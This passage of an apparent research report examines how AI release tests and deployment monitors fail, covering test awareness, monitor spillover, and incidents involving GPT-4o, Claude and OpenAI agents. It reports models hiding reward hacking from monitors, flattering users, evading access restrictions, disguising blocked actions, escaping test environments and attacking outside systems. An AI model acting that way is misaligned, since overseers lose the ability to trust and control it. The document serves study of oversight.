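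Yet models can learn to recognise alignment tests without any such training. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* expected this to happen by default wherever developers train modern models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that o3 said it was being tested for alignment in 2% of alignment tests before a stage of training that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tasks, and in 20.6% after it. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model was not mentioning tests more often everywhere. Anthropic had not trained Opus 4.5 on imitation honeypots, yet its attempt to reduce test recognition in that model apparently failed.

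Training on imitation honeypots may well have contributed to Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, but it was unlikely to be the only cause. Anthropic could measure how much it contributed by training two copies of one model, one with the honeypots and one without, and comparing how often each recognises unfamiliar tests. Testers have also used more realistic tests, in the form of simulated coding sessions that models could not reliably tell from real ones. They found no research sabotage by Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Opus 4.5, although both often refused some of the work.

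From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic has instead relied on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, stories about well-behaved AI systems and more varied safety tasks. It no longer trains on imitation honeypots, and it looks for fixes that carry over to tests outside the training data. It also writes new tests, and in simulations from summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) still found concerning behaviour in new scenarios after models had improved on the original blackmail tests.

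New tests can still miss serious problems. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had shown no sign of misalignment that severe. It has added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. How long these tests stay informative will depend partly on whether Anthropic trains future models on similar exercises.

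### Feedback spillover between monitors

In the Anthropic experiments, the held-out audit still worked after the training. Researchers call it "feedback spillover" when training against one monitor changes how well another works. In July 2026 a team at Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured this effect directly.

The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems. The model earned one point for passing a visible test, and could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its code. A monitor rated how suspicious each solution looked from 0 to 1, and the team subtracted that rating from the reward, sometimes at reduced weight. Honest runs solved only about 60% of the problems, so a model that could cheat without raising suspicion would score higher than an honest one.

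The team used six monitors. For four of them, a weaker and a stronger language model each read the solutions with and without Qwen's written reasoning. The other two were probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception or cheating in a model's internal activity. The team applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed Qwen's text, so any drop in a probe's accuracy came from a change in what Qwen wrote, not in how it represented deception internally. In each run, the team trained Qwen against one monitor and used the other five only to measure the result.

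The main measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between a monitor's average rating of cheating solutions and its average rating of honest ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = (mean rating of cheating solutions − mean rating of honest solutions) / standard deviation.

At zero, the monitor cannot tell the two apart. If the ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread, d′ converts directly into AUROC, the chance that a random cheating solution looks more suspicious than a random honest one:

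AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In one run, the team trained Qwen against the weaker language-model monitor with access to Qwen's reasoning. The stronger, held-out monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. At first it ranked a cheating solution and an honest one in the wrong order about once in 250 pairs, and by the end about once in five. The practical loss could be even larger. If a developer set the alarm to go off for 1% of honest solutions, and scores were normally distributed, a monitor with a d′ of 3.75 would catch about 92% of cheating, while one with a d′ of 1.25 would catch about 14%.

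The stronger monitor still flagged cheating solutions, but it also began to flag many honest ones because Qwen had started to write about all its code in a similar way. The probes lost all ability to separate the two groups for much the same reason. A developer that counted only missed cheating at a fixed alarm level would overlook the monitor's false alarms.

A monitor can also fail even if it still separates cheating from honest solutions as well as it did before training. The model may learn to cheat in ways that look less suspicious, while its honest solutions come to look even less suspicious. An alarm level set before training will then miss much of the cheating. The Aether team found some signs that held-out monitors fail this way more often than they lose separation. If so, developers could recover much of a monitor's value by resetting the alarm level after training, though they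 would need examples of the new model's cheating to do it.

The average results across runs were mixed:

- Training against the stronger language model improved the separation of most other monitors. Qwen rarely learned to fool it.
- Training against the weaker language model made the probes worse.
- Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse, perhaps even more than it harmed the other probe.

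The team could not have predicted the direction of these effects between probes and language models. In this experiment, a developer could not safely have assumed that one would still work after training against the other, even though the two examine different things.

None of the individual figures deserves much weight, because the team trained one small model in one environment, a few dozen times, and many of the error bars are wide. Most monitors also became slightly worse when the team trained against no monitor, probably because the model's solutions changed as it cheated more. The averages above allow for this, but the fall from 3.75 to 1.25 comes from a single run that the team chose as an example. The study shows that spillover can happen, but not how often it would happen in a large commercial model.

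The monitors that got worse tended to do so gradually, so a developer could check its held-out monitors several times during training and stop if they began to fail. But if it used those checks to decide which run to continue or which settings to change, it would be selecting models by the held-out measure. Checking occasionally, with a fixed rule for stopping, would select for that measure less strongly than repeatedly adjusting training in response to it.

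### Training that improves untouched measures

Safety training can also have wider benefits than its designers intended. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. They used 53 evaluations that other researchers had built separately to compare this model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training.

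The new model did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and declined significantly on 3. In a stricter test, the researchers used only health conversations for the 5% and measured the effect on other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. For instance, its score for good behaviour on a set of impossible coding tasks that reward cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers kept the conversations from the main experiment but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked. The benefit therefore came from what they rewarded and not from the conversations alone.

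The gains shrank as the evaluations became less like the training data. The average score rose by about 20 points on new examples of the trained traits, by 9.1 points across the 53 separate evaluations, and by 3.6 points across the 16 of those that used data from real conversations. These evaluations vary in difficulty and scoring, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer that estimated the benefit from the trained measure alone would probably have overstated it several times over.

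The model may have learned to behave well only when it noticed a test. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real use, which makes this less likely, but Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule it out. The model also refused more requests, in ordinary chats as well as tests. It still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases in which neither it nor the comparison model refused.

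Jagadeesh and colleagues found that results on different alignment evaluations were only weakly related across a range of OpenAI models. The average rank correlation was 0.107, where 1 would mean that two evaluations rank the models in the same order. A good result on one held-out test is therefore a poor predictor of results on others, and a developer needs several held-out tests to learn whether an improvement is general.

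### Should developers train on safety measures at all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, argues that developers need at least one test of what a model is really thinking, and must not train on that test or anything remotely similar. Otherwise they cannot make a good case that the model has not just learned to fool the test. He would prefer to use the model's written reasoning for this, ideally alongside other tests. He does not object to training on imperfect measures in general, since good behaviour in training is itself only a stand-in for good behaviour when the stakes are high.

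Kokotajlo was responding to a 2026 essay that favours using some safety measures in training. The essay points out that every common method of alignment training already does this, because the people or models that judge the answers are imperfect. It argues that today's models are fairly well aligned partly because of this training. That leaves the question of which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation.

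The essay accepts that training against a monitor can teach concealment. In an OpenAI experiment, researchers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. The model continued to cheat but stopped revealing it there. That monitor could not see the model's answers, however, which made it easier to fool. The essay suggests two ways to reduce the risk:

- Train against several strong monitors of different kinds. A model might find a way to satisfy one of them dishonestly, but satisfying them all may be harder than behaving well.
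- Respond to detected misbehaviour with something more specific than a penalty. A developer can repair the task that rewarded cheating, discard the bad example, or work out which principle the model broke and teach that principle.

The evidence partly supports both suggestions. Qwen rarely fooled the stronger monitor, and Anthropic's advice data reduced misbehaviour more broadly than data that imitated the test. But the Aether team trained against one monitor at a time, so its results do not show whether a group of monitors would remain effective when used together.

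In reply to Kokotajlo, the essay argues that keeping some tests out of training is valuable but has a drawback. If a developer never trains on anything that resembles a high-stakes situation, the model may not behave well in one. Claude 4's chat-only safety training is an example. The essay therefore accepts that developers might sometimes use nearly all of their measures in training, if the measures are diverse enough to make good behaviour the most likely result.

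A critic objected that developers need a held-out measure to find out whether good behaviour is the most likely result of training, and that giving it up would make sense only in an emergency. The essay's author replied that people can also judge a training method by thinking through what it rewards, and that parents teach children how to behave without setting situations aside to test them. The author conceded that intuitions about the results of training are often poor.

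The critic has the stronger argument. Kutasov and colleagues used an audit they had not trained on to learn that the advice data worked better than the imitation honeypots. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 separate evaluations to show that their training had general benefits. Both results are good evidence for training on some safety measures, but neither team could have obtained them if it had trained on all of its measures. For the same reason, a test can be more useful for rejecting finished models than for training them, as in Matt MacDermott's example.

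OpenAI's study of o3 shows how hard it is to interpret an improvement without such a measure. In one test, the model has an incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and release, the misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI was still trying to find out whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

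OpenAI also warns that repeatedly fixing the misbehaviour a monitor catches after release could weaken the monitor, even if nobody trains a model directly on its verdicts. The developer turns the caught cases into tests, and engineers improve the next model until it passes. If the model can detect monitoring, this process may favour models that misbehave only when they detect none.

The two sides are closest to agreeing about scheming. The essay's author would rather use training to remove careless work and reward hacking, and thinks developers should usually not deploy a model they catch scheming. The critic worries that if a company has already trained on a model's written reasoning to solve everyday product problems, that reasoning may no longer reveal a scheming model.

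## Which failures passed release tests at AI companies, and what caught them?

In four documented incidents in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic tested a model or product change, put it into use, and then found serious faults the tests had missed. GPT-4o's flattery and the behaviour of an OpenAI model built for long tasks support using a separate monitor. A set of faults in the systems that run Claude supports running the release tests themselves in production. Problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had several causes and somewhat support both approaches.

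### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please is called sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had done well on OpenAI's offline tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they talked about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update.

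The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training as a reward signal. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, training on ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the change looks like an improvement in the A/B test. OpenAI also watched user feedback for signs of trouble after launch, but ratings collected then would have the same bias.

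By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It did not say whether the feedback was ratings or written complaints. Complaints were probably more informative, since the ratings had favoured the update in the A/B test. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The problem therefore lasted about five days.

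Over-optimisation on user ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

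*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, argues that sycophancy was one of the most likely failures and not hard to test for. The criticism is fair because OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early-access phase for some updates. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

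### Did OpenAI go on to measure sycophancy in live traffic?

OpenAI measured sycophancy on both a fixed set of prompts and real replies for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On the fixed prompts, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

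The offline and live results agree well, which suggests that the improvement carried over to real use. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. The system card does not specify whether the same grader produced both the reward and the later measurements. If it did, the agreement between the offline and live results is weaker evidence.

The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), has no figure for sycophancy. It covers two related areas offline and in live traffic: emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and conversations where a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The offline conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models.

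Offline and live measurements sometimes disagree. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor offline but better in live traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. Both findings could be correct, since the offline conversations are much more extreme than ordinary use. The A/B tests were too small to give a clear answer for most of the other live comparisons, because bad replies in these areas are very rare. OpenAI therefore continues the measurements after launch and uses them to decide whether it needs more safeguards, such as sending certain conversations to a safer model. In March 2026, OpenAI again reviewed safety both offline and during live experiments for GPT-5.3 Instant.

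### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

A model can also get worse without any change to its training, because of the machines and software that run it. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, the routing system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to the balancing of traffic on August 29 made this more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.
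- From August 25, a configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that should rarely appear. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had syntax errors.
- In late August, a software update exposed a hidden compiler fault that could make the system discard the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had concealed this fault until Anthropic removed it.

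Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks, safety tests and performance metrics had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A test could easily miss the routing fault. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passes 90% of a test's items. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the score falls by only 0.7 points, even if every affected answer fails. That is about half the standard error of a 400-item test. A developer would need about 7,000 new items for the fall to be twice the standard error. Rerunning the gate's own test in production makes small changes easier to see, because the difficulty of the items stays the same.

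Some users fared worse than average because once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it usually sent the follow-up messages there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

Anthropic fixed the routing fault on September 4, which was 30 days after it began, but the fix didn't reach every platform until September 18. It dealt with the other two faults in 8 to 18 days, depending on the model. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults.

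Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Both changes were necessary, because an insensitive test would miss the routing fault even in production, and a more sensitive test would still miss it if the test's requests did not pass through the affected routing system. On Google's cloud platform, the fault affected fewer than 4 in a million requests.

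A developer can also run its own test questions to check a live system without reading users' conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation because they restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

Checks other than quality tests can also find such faults. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check individual parts of a program. Anthropic did add an automatic check for unexpected characters, which should detect that symptom much sooner than a general quality score would. A unit test might have missed the compiler fault, which came and went depending on unrelated operations and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

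### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The underlying models had not changed.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that the change would make Claude Code slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss of capability acceptable, but many users disagreed. It reversed the change on April 7.

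Users complained, but most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more visible. Someone monitoring only their choice of setting could have wrongly concluded that they were satisfied.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it instead deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had a record of why it had taken earlier steps. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff.

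The bug went unnoticed partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for a long time. An unrelated internal experiment also made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days.

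The third change, on April 16, was an instruction in the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline on its evaluations. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

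The 3% drop comes from a single evaluation, so it doesn't show how much worse Claude Code became overall. Chance may also have exaggerated it, as tends to happen with the biggest drop in a large set of evaluations (the winner's curse). But both models did worse on the same evaluation, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The incident also illustrates how the choice of tests can favour one kind of change. Claude Code's early evaluations covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and Anthropic later added evaluations of more complex behaviours. An instruction to write less could do well on a test of concision while making the code worse. Anthropic did not publish a list of the evaluations it used before this release, so it is unclear whether this happened.

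Stella Laurenzo, a user without access to Anthropic's tests, saw signs of the decline when she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* recounts. She found that Claude had begun editing files sooner, after less research. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms she described fit the causes Anthropic found. Her analysis was in effect a separate monitor, since it measured how Claude worked rather than scoring the finished task.

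Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. It will also run longer trials of changes that might make the model less capable, and release them gradually. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When it gave the reviewer the code change that caused the memory bug, along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

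### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unaided for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to the model, which then behaved in ways the company's existing deployment tests had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its outside access and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems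 and disguised what it was doing after a security check blocked it.

OpenAI's usual safeguards checked one action at a time, but these failures developed over a long series of actions, some of which looked acceptable on their own. Tests designed for shorter tasks also gave a model less time to keep trying. The unauthorised publication happened during a capability test of the model's research ability and revealed a safety problem that the deployment tests had missed.

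OpenAI paused access to the model and made new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews all of a session and can pause the session. OpenAI's account gives no dates for the start of access or the pause, so the delay in catching the failures is unknown.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so the rerun is a weak test of how they would handle new kinds of failure. OpenAI also reported that better results on the new tests correlated with safer behaviour in use, and that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks after restoring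 access. In September, however, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents had again got out of a secure test environment despite earlier security upgrades.

OpenAI made more use of tests based on incidents when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. After another incident, involving the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, it created very hard hacking exercises that offered an unauthorised shortcut through systems outside the task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training but had not built training exercises to match this test. In a separate test, which OpenAI wrote after Astra's training was complete, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction 64% of the time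 and Astra 19%.

These results are better evidence than a score on the original incidents would be, since Astra had to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar tests. But the UK AI Security Institute still found serious misbehaviour with a new test of its own, a set of difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently in reality. Still, its perfect result on OpenAI's exercises did not rule out similar behaviour elsewhere.

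### Which incidents call for a separate monitor?

The evidence comes mainly from the companies' own accounts, which can include only the failures that someone noticed. The incidents show ways that gates fail, but not how often they fail or how many problems have escaped both testing and monitoring.

| Incident | Why the tests missed it | What revealed it | Time until a fix | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
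| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No sycophancy test, and user ratings used in both training and testing | Early usage, internal signals and user feedback | 3 days to a partial fix, about 5 to full withdrawal | Sycophancy tests, and more weight for expert testers |
| Claude's serving faults, August–September 2025 | Insensitive tests that did not run continuously in production | User complaints | 8 to 30 days | More sensitive tests, run continuously in production |
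| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Too few evaluations, a bug limited to resumed sessions, and a known cost that users rejected | User complaints, then broader evaluations | 4 to 34 days | Broader evaluations, and staff use of the public version |
| OpenAI's long-running model, reported July 2026 | Tests designed for shorter tasks | Limited internal use | No dates published | Tests based on the incidents, and monitoring of whole sessions |

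If OpenAI had rerun its release tests after launching GPT-4o, the model would probably have passed again, because the offline tests did not cover sycophancy and the A/B test measured approval. A sycophancy test in the release gate could have filled this gap. But as long as OpenAI trained on user ratings, it also needed a monitor that did not depend on whether users liked the replies. Of the four incidents, this is the only one with good evidence of over-optimisation, and it supports a separate monitor most strongly.

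Rerunning the release tests would not have exposed the long-running model's behaviour either, because their tasks were too short. There is no evidence that OpenAI had over-optimised the model for those tests. Observing real use exposed the behaviour because OpenAI did not have to predict each kind of failure beforehand. The incident therefore supports using a separate monitor, ideally during a limited release, when the developer can still pause the system.

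Claude's serving faults, by contrast, support using release tests to monitor deployment. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model that had passed its tests still performed as well on every system. Because the live system differed from the test system, Anthropic needed to run the same tests in production to check this directly. It first had to make the tests more sensitive, because the old ones could have kept missing the faults even if run continuously.

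For Claude Code, the answer depends on which change caused the problem. The memory bug is a reason to run the release tests on the exact public product, as long as some of them resume an idle session. The prompt instruction is a reason to test more broadly before release, since Anthropic had already run the narrower set of tests and found nothing wrong. The lower reasoning setting is a reason to measure separately what users want, because the original tests correctly detected a small loss of ability but could not show whether users would accept it.

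Complaints served as that separate measure in the three incidents involving the public, but they were slow to reveal Claude's problems. Each fault affected only some users, at different times, so early reports looked like ordinary variation. GPT-4o's new personality reached everyone within two days and was much easier to notice. Complaints may work even less well as people leave agents to work alone. One Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ warned that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent, but that in an automated process it may stay hidden until several tasks later.

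## How different must a monitor be to catch what the gate missed?

A deployment monitor catches the failures a release gate missed only if the two make different mistakes. Using another company's model as the grader may add little, because language models tend to get the same cases wrong. Some failures are so rare that even a large random sample of conversations would probably contain none, so developers need other ways to find them.

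### What correlated misses cost

Suppose the gate and the monitor each miss 10% of real failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the monitor catches nine-tenths of what got past the gate. More generally, if each has a miss rate p and their misses have a correlation ρ, the share of failures that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The monitor then catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the gate's misses. For p = 10%, this gives:

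| Correlation ρ | Failures that both miss | Share of the gate's misses that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A less accurate monitor can therefore be the better choice. A monitor that misses 30% of failures, independently of the gate, catches 70% of what the gate missed, while one that misses only 10% but has a correlation of 0.5 with the gate catches 45%. False alarms also matter. A monitor that flagged half of all replies at random would be independent of the gate and catch half of its misses, but it would be useless because it would also flag half of the good replies.

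The more safeguards developers add, the more misleading it becomes to assume that they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which each safeguard fails 10% of the time. Ten such safeguards would all fail in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in one in ten if they all failed in the same cases.

Misses can be correlated even if neither check influences the other. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains this by giving each fault its own chance of escaping each check. Suppose 90% of faults are easy to detect, and each check misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses 91% of those. Each check then misses 10% of all faults, but 8.3% escape both, so the monitor catches only 17% of what the gate missed.

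Now suppose a tenth of failures are hard only for the gate, another tenth are hard only for the monitor, and the miss rates are otherwise the same. Each check still misses 10% of failures, but only 0.19% get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeating the same kind of check can never do better than independence on average, while combining different kinds can, if each is strong where the other is weak.

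### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would have independent errors. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, much like a release gate, before the researchers ran it on a million more.

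Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Each shared fault the researchers analysed appeared at both universities.

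About half of the faults involved more than one version of the program. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, a gate can make later checks less independent, because the failures that remain are also hard for similar checks to catch. The experiment covered one short program, and the researchers concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

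In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

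Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs. Unlike voting programs, a gate or a monitor can raise an alarm alone, but adding a second check also removes individual mistakes more easily than shared ones.

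### Do language models miss the same failures?

Developers often use language models as graders, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

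These shared errors affect grading, because a model that grades without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade 39 others this way. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, beyond what their accuracy would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

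More recent work has measured how much a panel of judges adds. If k judges have an average error correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

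Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as the models. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. Some of the questions were also ambiguous. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

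Better models do not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07.

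A developer should not choose a monitor on low correlation alone, because the small models' low correlation with the leading ones may partly reflect near-random errors. Suppose the gate's grader is wrong 8% of the time and all errors are missed failures. A small model that is wrong 34% of the time would then catch about 55% of the gate's misses, compared with about 40% for another leading model and 50% for a coin toss.

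Model judges may also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on requirements that a program could check, such as whether a response contained commas. When a response failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. A vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did.

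But judges may seem to favour their own answers only because they cannot identify the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced each judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too. The researchers estimate that uncertainty on hard questions explains about 90% of the self-preference in earlier experiments.

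Either explanation is a problem for a developer that grades a model with a closely related model, because the grader is least reliable where the model fails. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the grader favours models from its own family, a grader from another company should help. If the questions are hard for all current models, the grader must be given information that the model did not have, such as an answer key or a record of what happened.

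### Five ways to make a monitor different

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with backup safety systems. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) lists six ways two systems can differ, including their designers, their software and the signals they measure. If a shared fault could disable a safety function, the US nuclear regulator required a different backup and a documented reason to think the same fault would not disable the backup too. The regulator revised its guidance on such faults in 2024.

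A developer can ask for similar reasons from anyone who proposes a monitor. The monitor can differ from the gate in five main ways:

- Construct: A monitor for a different property can catch failures that the gate does not cover. GPT-4o's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so a better grader for the existing tests would not have helped. Changing the construct does not correct errors in how the gate measures its own property.
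- Input data: Live conversations can reveal failures that the gate's test items never trigger, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only in resumed sessions. They also remove the effect of a lucky choice of test items. But if the grader mistakes confident inventions for facts, it will do so in live conversations as well.
- Grader: A new grader can remove errors specific to the old one, such as a preference for long replies. A different kind of evidence is likely to help more than a different brand of model. For instance, a program can compare a chatbot's claim that it searched the web with the log of its tool calls, and a persuasive reply won't change the log.
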